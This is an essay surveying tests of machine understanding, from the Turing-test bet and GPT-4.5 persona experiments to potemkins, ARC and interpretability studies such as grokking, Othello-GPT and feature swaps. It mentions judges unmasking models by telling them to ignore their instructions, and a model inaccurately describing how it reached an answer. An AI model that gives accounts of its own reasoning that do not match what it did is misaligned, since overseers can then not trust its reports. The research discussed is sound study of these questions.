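Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, with the winnings going to charity. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), each explains why he expects to win. Kapor argues that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn about bodies, places and feelings is never written down. A machine that has only read books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge could expose the gap by asking about ordinary human life. Kurzweil replies that the test requires only convincing responses to such questions. He also maintains that tricks alone couldn't fool a competent judge.

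The rules set two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human. The judges must also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The two-hour interviews are long, but three judges are a small sample. If each judge decided by tossing a coin, the computer would meet the first condition half the time.

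Nobody has won the bet yet, and it runs until the end of 2029. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced a third of the judges in five minutes that it was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed, posted a transcript and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he now thinks 2029 may be too cautious a prediction. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the rules of the bet, and they put the chance at 85%.

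### Five minutes with two strangers

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known Turing tests of language models. In a public online version, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Each judge talked to one partner at a time, so they could not compare GPT-4 with a human side by side.

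Jones and Bergen's later experiments, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), used Turing's arrangement. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, the judge chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen, with messages of up to 300 characters, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games, and a typical conversation was eight messages long.

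Some models received only a short prompt that told them to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human and gave some background, such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, some judges chatted with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

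| System | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Overall, judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person 73% of the time. Five minutes might have been too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, but its successor GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the same persona, and ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

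These results clearly meet the standard of Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 without the persona also meets it, since judges identified it only 64% of the time. But ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, came within three points of the standard among the Prolific workers, so meeting it can't show very much. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which judges must do no better than chance.

The persona's effect matters more here than the pass itself. The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's share of wins, from 36% to 73%, but they only told the model how to come across and added nothing to its knowledge of the world. If the test mainly measured understanding, a change of manner shouldn't have made so much difference. The judges' reasons support this, since they were most often about style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. Small talk took place in 61% of games, and only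 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning of the kind Turing had in mind. Rapaport, borrowing Dennett's terms, distinguishes "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and most of these games were friendly.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to win a game the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. But they admit that the human witnesses, who weren't coached, might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

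Being good at something can also count against a machine. Judges were unusually accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. A model that explained quantum mechanics clearly would fail the test more often than one that pretended not to know about it. Failing is therefore poor evidence that a machine doesn't understand.

In his bet with Kurzweil, Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose the machine. In the experiments, these questions were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about being in love or standing in the wind. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. However, the judges were not chosen for expertise, and a determined expert with two hours might find gaps they missed. Kurzweil's claim that a competent questioner would soon identify a machine without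 understanding remains untested.

### What a human test takes for granted

A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and then lets her drive for decades. He doesn't check whether she would recognise a pedestrian carrying a ladder. He can rely on a small sample because, in people, the abilities he tests come with many others that he doesn't. A machine that passed the same test might lack some of those untested abilities.

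Psychologists ran into this problem when they gave language models tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a classic task for children, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child who knows what is in the bag has to say what the other person thinks is in it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which a research assistant wrote forty new tasks of this kind, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would believe the label.

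That mistake would be worrying in a six-year-old. But later researchers found that many of the models' errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see into a transparent bag. This suggests that the models could represent beliefs but didn't connect "transparent" with seeing. The psychologists who designed the test had no reason to check for that connection, because every child who takes it has looked through a window. The failures were in models from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones, but a pass by a newer model should be interpreted with the same care.

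### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis and three colleagues turned this worry into a definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Take a concept such as the haiku. Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting poems into haikus and others, and let F be the set of all the ways in which people might sort them, including the usual misunderstandings. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every *f* in F,

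*f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for all x in S  ⟹  *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets the questions in S right must have the concept right, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers. Exams work for people because short keystones exist. A student who can say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables will probably recognise one. But a machine might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, so that its *f* lies outside F. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions about haikus wrong. Mancoridis and her colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

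"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they often failed to classify examples of it, produce one under given constraints or edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

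The failure rate was 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The scale is set so that pure guessing scores 1. Guessing between two answers is wrong half the time, so a sorting score of 0.55 means that the models sorted about 27 or 28 of every hundred examples wrongly, which is still a lot for systems that had just given the definition.

Some students can recite a definition but not use it. If such students are common, definitions aren't keystones for people either, and people and machines differ less than the tests suggest. Some of the literary tasks are also unfair to language models, because they depend on rhyme and the models receive text as numbered tokens, without sound. Neither objection explains GPT-4o's mistake with the poem very well, since a student who can tell that two words don't rhyme would normally use that knowledge when choosing the word.

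Mancoridis and her colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and later asked them whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself far more often than DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Potemkins may therefore be less common in models that check their work, and the rates from 2025 may not apply to the models of late 2026. Whatever the rates, a correct definition is good evidence of understanding only if the machine's possible errors resemble ours.

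### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom.

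Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that don't. The reasoning didn't help on easy puzzles and helped a good deal on medium ones, but both kinds of model failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude could solve the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

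Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the shortest solution for *n* disks has 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is over a million for twenty disks. He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models were marked down for not solving them. When he asked models for a program that prints the moves, rather than the moves themselves, they did well with fifteen disks. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his complaint about the unsolvable puzzles was correct.

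The complaint about length explains only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out thirteen disks (8,191 moves) but leaves room for ten (1,023 moves), and models were already failing at around that size. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the length problem, but the models still went wrong at about eight disks. When the researchers removed the impossible versions of River Crossing, however, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

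Someone can understand a puzzle and still make a slip in a long list of moves. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a person who gets each one right 99.9% of the time will finish without a mistake on only about 36% of attempts. Understanding the puzzle means seeing that one can move *n* disks by moving the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and putting the others back on top. A working program puts that idea to use, but writing one isn't strong evidence that a model understands it, because the program appears in many textbooks. A better test would be to change the rules slightly and see whether the model could adapt the method.

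### Games without instructions

The computer scientist François Chollet designed his test, ARC, so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. Becoming very good at chess after millions of games counts for little under this definition. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

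For about five years, language models did very badly on the puzzles, which most people found easy. But by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version, ARC-AGI-1. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025.

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses small video games instead of grids. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete all the games. At release, the best score for a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

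The two September results come from different harnesses, the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of what has happened so far. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's model, so it treats the 62.7% from that harness as the figure for comparisons. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

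Which figure matters depends on which system the claim is about. Chen and colleagues wanted every claim to name the system that understands, and the candidates here are the model with a standard harness and the model with OpenAI's harness. The second figure is fair, since people also do worse at long tasks if they can't take notes. But if someone else's software selects what to remember, the learning is partly due to that software.

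The games were meant to be new, so the rise from almost nothing in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. But the games may be less new once developers know what kind to expect and can train on similar ones. This matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, by which two systems with the same score could differ enormously if one had practised on a million such games and the other had seen none.

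### Finding the shortest rule

Hector Zenil, of King's College London, objects to ARC for another reason. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that it requires a system to behave like a human, and that humans are a poor standard because they are bad at logic and arithmetic. His team published a different kind of test in *Nature Communications* in 2026, one that measures how well a system can find the rule behind some data and use it to predict what comes next.

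It is based on compression. As in Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, something is simple if a short program can produce it. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 could come from a program that lists the five numbers or from one that squares 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a million terms, the list would fill a book, while the rule would still fit on one line. Only the rule gives the next term. A truly random sequence has no such rule, so even a perfect system couldn't predict it. Zenil calls a system superintelligent if it finds such rules flawlessly and predicts everything that can be predicted. He thinks science works the same way, by replacing long tables of planetary positions with a short law. The EQUATION program for falling bodies did this on a small scale.

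Zenil's team gave leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, problems in which they had to continue short sequences, generate them, or work backwards from data to a model. Newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as a sign that companies tune their models to do well on tests designed for people, which makes them *look* more intelligent. He was nonetheless surprised by how far pure language models had got, and now thinks they compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning.

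His explanation of the decline is possible, but there are others. Companies often make a new version cheaper to run, or train it for long tasks such as programming, and either could hurt its performance on short sequences. The models date from before June 2026, so the result can't be extended to GPT-6 Astra.

The test avoids one human bias but doesn't measure understanding directly. In *SuperARC*, a 2025 preprint, Zenil's team reported that their own method, which combines statistics with a search through small programs, outperformed the language models on short binary sequences. The method is well suited to a test of this skill. Few people would say it understands more than a language model, because it can't talk about anything and doesn't know what the sequences could be used for. But someone who equates understanding with compression would have to accept that it does understand more, at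 least about binary sequences.

### Whether the results add up

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego answer yes. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth across many areas. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, or a mind that works like ours, because an intelligent alien wouldn't have one. They cite the 73% result from the Turing test, along with success at mathematics competitions, difficult exams and programming. They argue that since we credit other people with intelligence for what they say and do, we should be willing to do the same for machines.

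This is the other-minds reply with far better evidence than was available in 1980. Critics who say that models only recombine their training data now have to explain how models solved problems that nobody had solved before. A single strange mistake doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, since intelligent people are fooled by optical illusions.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the inference carries over from people to machines. In a 2024 essay on the Turing test in *Science*, she compared fluent language with chess. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without the general intelligence people had once thought necessary. Her essay for Quanta Magazine describes a similar disappointment with Winograd schemas, sentences that researchers designed to be easy only for someone who understands them. In "The sports car passed the mail truck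 because it was going faster", the reader has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "faster" is replaced with "slower". A program that has learned that "sports car" and "fast" tend to occur together can get both versions right without any idea of overtaking.

Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give such examples. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues look at the whole range of what models can do, and it is hard to believe that shortcuts explain all of it. Mitchell asks, for each ability, whether the machine's method would also work in other situations. Both could be right if current systems have a broad intelligence that is less reliable than ours. Breadth might be enough for the behavioural version of the Singularity argument, as long as the systems are reliable in the abilities needed for research.

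In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for shortcuts in how models solve puzzles like those in ARC by asking them to state the rule they had used as well as the answer. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules often relied on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, and captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many still stated the right rule but couldn't apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore gave them too much credit on text and too little on images.

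## Experiments on what happens inside language models

Asking a model to state its rule helps only if the answer matches the rule it used. Researchers can also examine a neural network directly by recording every number it computes, changing some of them and running the same input again, which nobody can do with a person. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these numbers to try to work out how a network arrives at its answers.

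A remembered answer and a worked-out one can look the same from the outside. A pupil who writes that 7 × 8 is 56 may have memorized it or added up eights. A teacher can find out which by setting a problem the pupil hasn't seen, but a language model's training text is so large that even its developers can rarely be sure a question is new to the model.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

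As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find out whether these contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that tries to predict the information from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned and *b* is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the probe's answer is yes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe of this kind that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

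This result shows that the activations differ systematically between true and false statements, but not that the network uses the difference.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers there found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongest when a picture, or a text in any language, concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

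A pattern that merely accompanied mentions of the bridge would not have had this effect, so an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe. But the pattern never reaches ten times its normal maximum when the network runs on its own, so the experiment shows what the pattern can do and leaves its everyday role less certain. Replacing one ordinary state with another and correctly predicting a specific new answer is more convincing. Researchers also disagree about the method that found the pattern, because it has also extracted sensible-looking patterns from networks with random, untrained weights.

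### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a network had switched from storing answers to calculating them, and worked out how it did so. They trained a one-layer network of the type used in language models to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 is 2. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 is 13. Of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, the researchers trained the network on some, with their answers, and kept others for testing.

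At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The trained network treats each number as an angle. A full circle stands for 113, so 55 becomes about 175.2° and 71 about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The circle takes care of starting again at 113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle, and combines two angles with the identities

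cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

sin(ω(*a* + *b*)) = sin(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added, and multiplying them by ω = 2π*k*/113 turns them into angles in radians. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once if *k* is 1, twice if *k* is 2, and so on.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), summed over five values of *k*

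A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With *k* = 1, the answer 13 scores 1, while 12 and 14 each score about 0.998. With *k* = 2, the closest rivals are 69 and 70. A number that scores nearly as high as the right answer on one circle usually scores much lower on another, so adding the scores from five circles widens the margin.

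Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network. Removing the parts that carry out the method left only the memorised answers, and removing everything else left only the method. They did both at many points during training and found that the method was already in place before the scores on new sums jumped. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers that the network no longer needed. For a while, then, anyone judging the network by its test scores alone would have underrated it, because it contained a general method but still scored as if it had only memorised answers.

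This is a real counterpart to the choice between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, except that nobody wrote the equation. The network is extremely limited. It can't subtract or explain why 55 + 71 is 13. The case also doesn't show how often large models do the same thing, since they learn from text about everything at once rather than from one table of sums.

### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

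Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a network based on GPT-2, only on such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. It reliably produced legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. Leaving out that opening removed a quarter of the possible games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, while more complicated ones got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. But the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe might be computing the position by itself. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this worry with a climate model. A trained program could find jet streams in the model's numbers, but nobody would conclude that the model understands jet streams.

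Nanda and colleagues answered much of this doubt in a second study. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes could then read every square almost perfectly. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can do little of the computation itself.

Both teams also altered the network's record of the board, by changing a disc's colour or erasing a disc. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is hard to explain unless the network uses its record of the board to choose moves.

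The network doesn't use only its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it relied on that record less in the last few moves of a game. Later researchers found that it also contains many narrow rules, including some that favour edge squares late in the game because players often fill those last. And a board with 64 squares, each in one of three states, is much easier to keep track of than a hospital ward or a war.

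### A rhyme and a sum

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and graphed how the features behind a particular answer affected each other. They then suppressed or added features to test the graphs. Keller and Eisenmann describe the graph for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It showed the model getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, instead of recalling a stored answer directly.

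In another experiment, the model continued a poem after a line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the next line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although it was trained to predict one word at a time, the model had learned to prepare a word several places ahead.

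The researchers also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the total is near 92, while others work out that the last digit must be 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

So a model can explain correctly how to add while misdescribing how it added. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with people who confidently give reasons for choices they never made. The finding doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, since a person who adds quickly by feel and can also teach the school method understands it rather well. But it does make a model's fluent explanation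 poor evidence of how it reached an answer. It also suggests one way in which potemkins could arise, since a definition and its use may come from separate parts of the network.

The graphs have serious limits. Each one covers a single prompt, people have to label and group the features by hand, and many features don't correspond to anything recognisable. Anthropic's researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successes show only what such a model sometimes does.

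### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately before Isaac Newton explained them with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

They trained a network on simulated solar systems, in which it had to predict where each planet would be next, and it became very accurate at this. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to state the force acting on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

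*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had been using anything like this law to predict orbits, the new task should have been easy. Its forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's answers. It came up with nonsensical formulas, and with different ones for different samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true state of each system.

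This is the kind of failure Deutsch would expect. The network's competence at orbits did not carry over to a problem that could be solved at once using the law, so it had no reach. The same study also gives reason for caution about Othello. When the researchers trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs in the wrong place but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Perhaps the activations contain the full board, as the probes suggest, but further training draws more readily on the part that determines which moves are legal.

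The orbit study tests how a network adapts, which shows only indirectly what is inside it. Part of the network might compute something like gravity without the new task using it. The network was also trained only on orbits. Large language models are trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, so we can't assume the result applies to them. The study does show that excellent predictions, even in situations new to the network, are compatible with having no general law.

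### Concepts a model is ready to mention

An Anthropic study from July 2026 looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activity of one layer would affect the activity of the last layer, from which the model's words come. They averaged the effect over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

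J = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)]

Here *h* stands for the activity, the fraction is the rate at which the last layer changes when the earlier one does, and E means the average over many texts. Applying J to the activity at any moment gives a ranked list of words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from whatever happens to come next in one text.

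One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list for the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The replacement produced the predicted new answer in 70% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

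To rule out the possibility that the pattern for "ant" simply contained a trace of "6", Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. Swapping the concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

They also tested whether different processes can use the same pattern. They swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. The model's top answer was the one they predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. Chance would give almost no successes, so a rate of about half is impressive, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

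An experiment with Spanish passages best shows the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lists during every task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the same information in each of these tasks, but the model used it only to name the language and the author.

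Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the most active of these patterns throughout a band of layers. The model could still judge the tone of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the written working held information that the patterns would otherwise have had to hold.

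Gurnee and colleagues compare all this with the global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. With the patterns suppressed, the model described its own experiences in a flat, mechanical way, but it described the feelings of imaginary people the same way. The patterns therefore seem to support rich writing about experience in general, which is a reason to be cautious about the model's statements about its own experience.

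The method detects only concepts that have a one-word name in the model's vocabulary. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other, and no one can interpret some of the lists. The researchers also studied their own company's models, but Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that understanding in language models comes in grades. They assume that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of connection.

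| Kind of understanding | What the network has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal state for many descriptions of the same thing | The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Links between such states that match the facts and may change with them | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
| Principled | One procedure that produces many separate facts | Addition modulo 113 |

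The table helps organize the experiments because each row requires a different test. Finding a pattern for the bridge doesn't show whether the network can follow a changing situation, and a network can follow one without having a general principle. By this scheme, the orbit network seems to track a changing world well but lack the principle behind it.

Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that the addition network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts, relies on true mathematics and gets new cases right. Their conclusion is too generous if explanatory understanding means being able to answer new questions about *why* something is so. The network answers new questions of only one form. It embodies a principle but cannot apply it to another problem, so it seems closer to Dennett's competence without comprehension, although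 Dennett would call the difference one of degree.

They rate large models as a whole less highly, describing them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model may answer one question from a stored phrase, another by a crude association and a third by a general procedure, and often several of these contribute to the same answer. In their example from logic, a model has a circuit for valid arguments, but its associations interfere, so it is still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are implausible, such as that all vegetations are institutions.

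Some researchers have started to separate the mechanisms behind stored and worked-out answers in large models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study that sorted a model's weights by whether many inputs depend on them or only a few. Removing the weights that few inputs depend on suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but largely spared logical reasoning. The separation is rough and covers a whole model, so it can't show which mechanism produced a given answer.

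Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's success on a wide range of tasks is a weak reason to trust it on the next one, since nobody can tell from outside which mechanism will produce the answer. They also thought that models were much better at applying principles learned in training than at discovering new ones while solving a problem, citing ARC as evidence. Scores from 2026 have made that evidence outdated. But high scores don't show which mechanisms produced them, and nobody has yet traced how a model solves ARC puzzles in anything like the detail available for addition modulo 113.

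### More syntax

Searle could accept all these results and call each mechanism more syntax. If someone replaced a slip of paper in the Chinese Room, different answers would come out, and the man still wouldn't know what they meant. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in a model's internal numbers is the same kind of change.

He could add that the researchers chose the word "spider", but they couldn't have chosen just any label. If they had called the pattern "kettle", they could not have predicted that replacing it would change the answer from 8 to 6. This answers the objection that anything can count as representing anything, much as Chalmers and Block answered the wall example. It doesn't completely determine what the pattern is about. Othello-GPT's record would fit any other game with the same structure equally well, much as Searle once said that Deep Blue's symbols could stand for dance steps.

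The results strengthen the systems reply, because its defenders can now point to how a model produces an answer as well as to the answer itself. Othello-GPT has learned more than which move follows which. It keeps a record of the board, which appears in neither its input nor its output, and its moves depend on that record. The defenders still need a reason to think that such a record amounts to meaning, and whether it does depends on which theory of meaning is right.

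Inferential-role theories gain the most support. If the meaning of "spider" lies in what follows from it, then a state that leads to the answer eight legs, and whose replacement leads to six, is good evidence of that meaning. The failed swaps count against this reading in those cases, because a concept should work in every inference that depends on it. A follower of Millikan would ask what training selected a state for. There is a good case that Othello-GPT's record of the board has a function, since it helped the network predict legal moves, and a wrong entry in it would be a genuine mistake. By the same standard, the orbit network's states have the function of tracking positions, and there is little reason to say that any of them represents a force.

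Dennett judges attributions of belief by how well they predict behaviour, so the inside of a system matters less to him. For him, the experiments only help to explain why such predictions work and when they will fail. Causal theories require a link from the state to actual spiders, which none of the experiments provides. Harnad would make a similar complaint about Othello-GPT, whose record of the board is connected only to the names of moves.

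If meaning requires consciousness, as Searle came to think, the evidence counts only for someone who also accepts a theory that ties consciousness to what a system does. Dehaene and Naccache accept such a theory. They hold that becoming conscious of something is nothing more than its entry into a global workspace, and they regard the July study as a landmark for that reason. They also warn that Claude lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and much of the brain's feedback between regions. On their theory, experiments like these could in principle settle whether a machine is conscious. Searle would answer that they have described another function, which a computer could perform without being conscious or understanding anything.

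## AI systems that do research, and whether people can follow their work

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were running experiments for the companies that build them, and one unreleased model had produced hundreds of mathematical papers. This bears on Kurzweil's claims that machines can do the work of design and discovery, with or without understanding, and that people will then be unable to follow that work.

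### How much research the machines do

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

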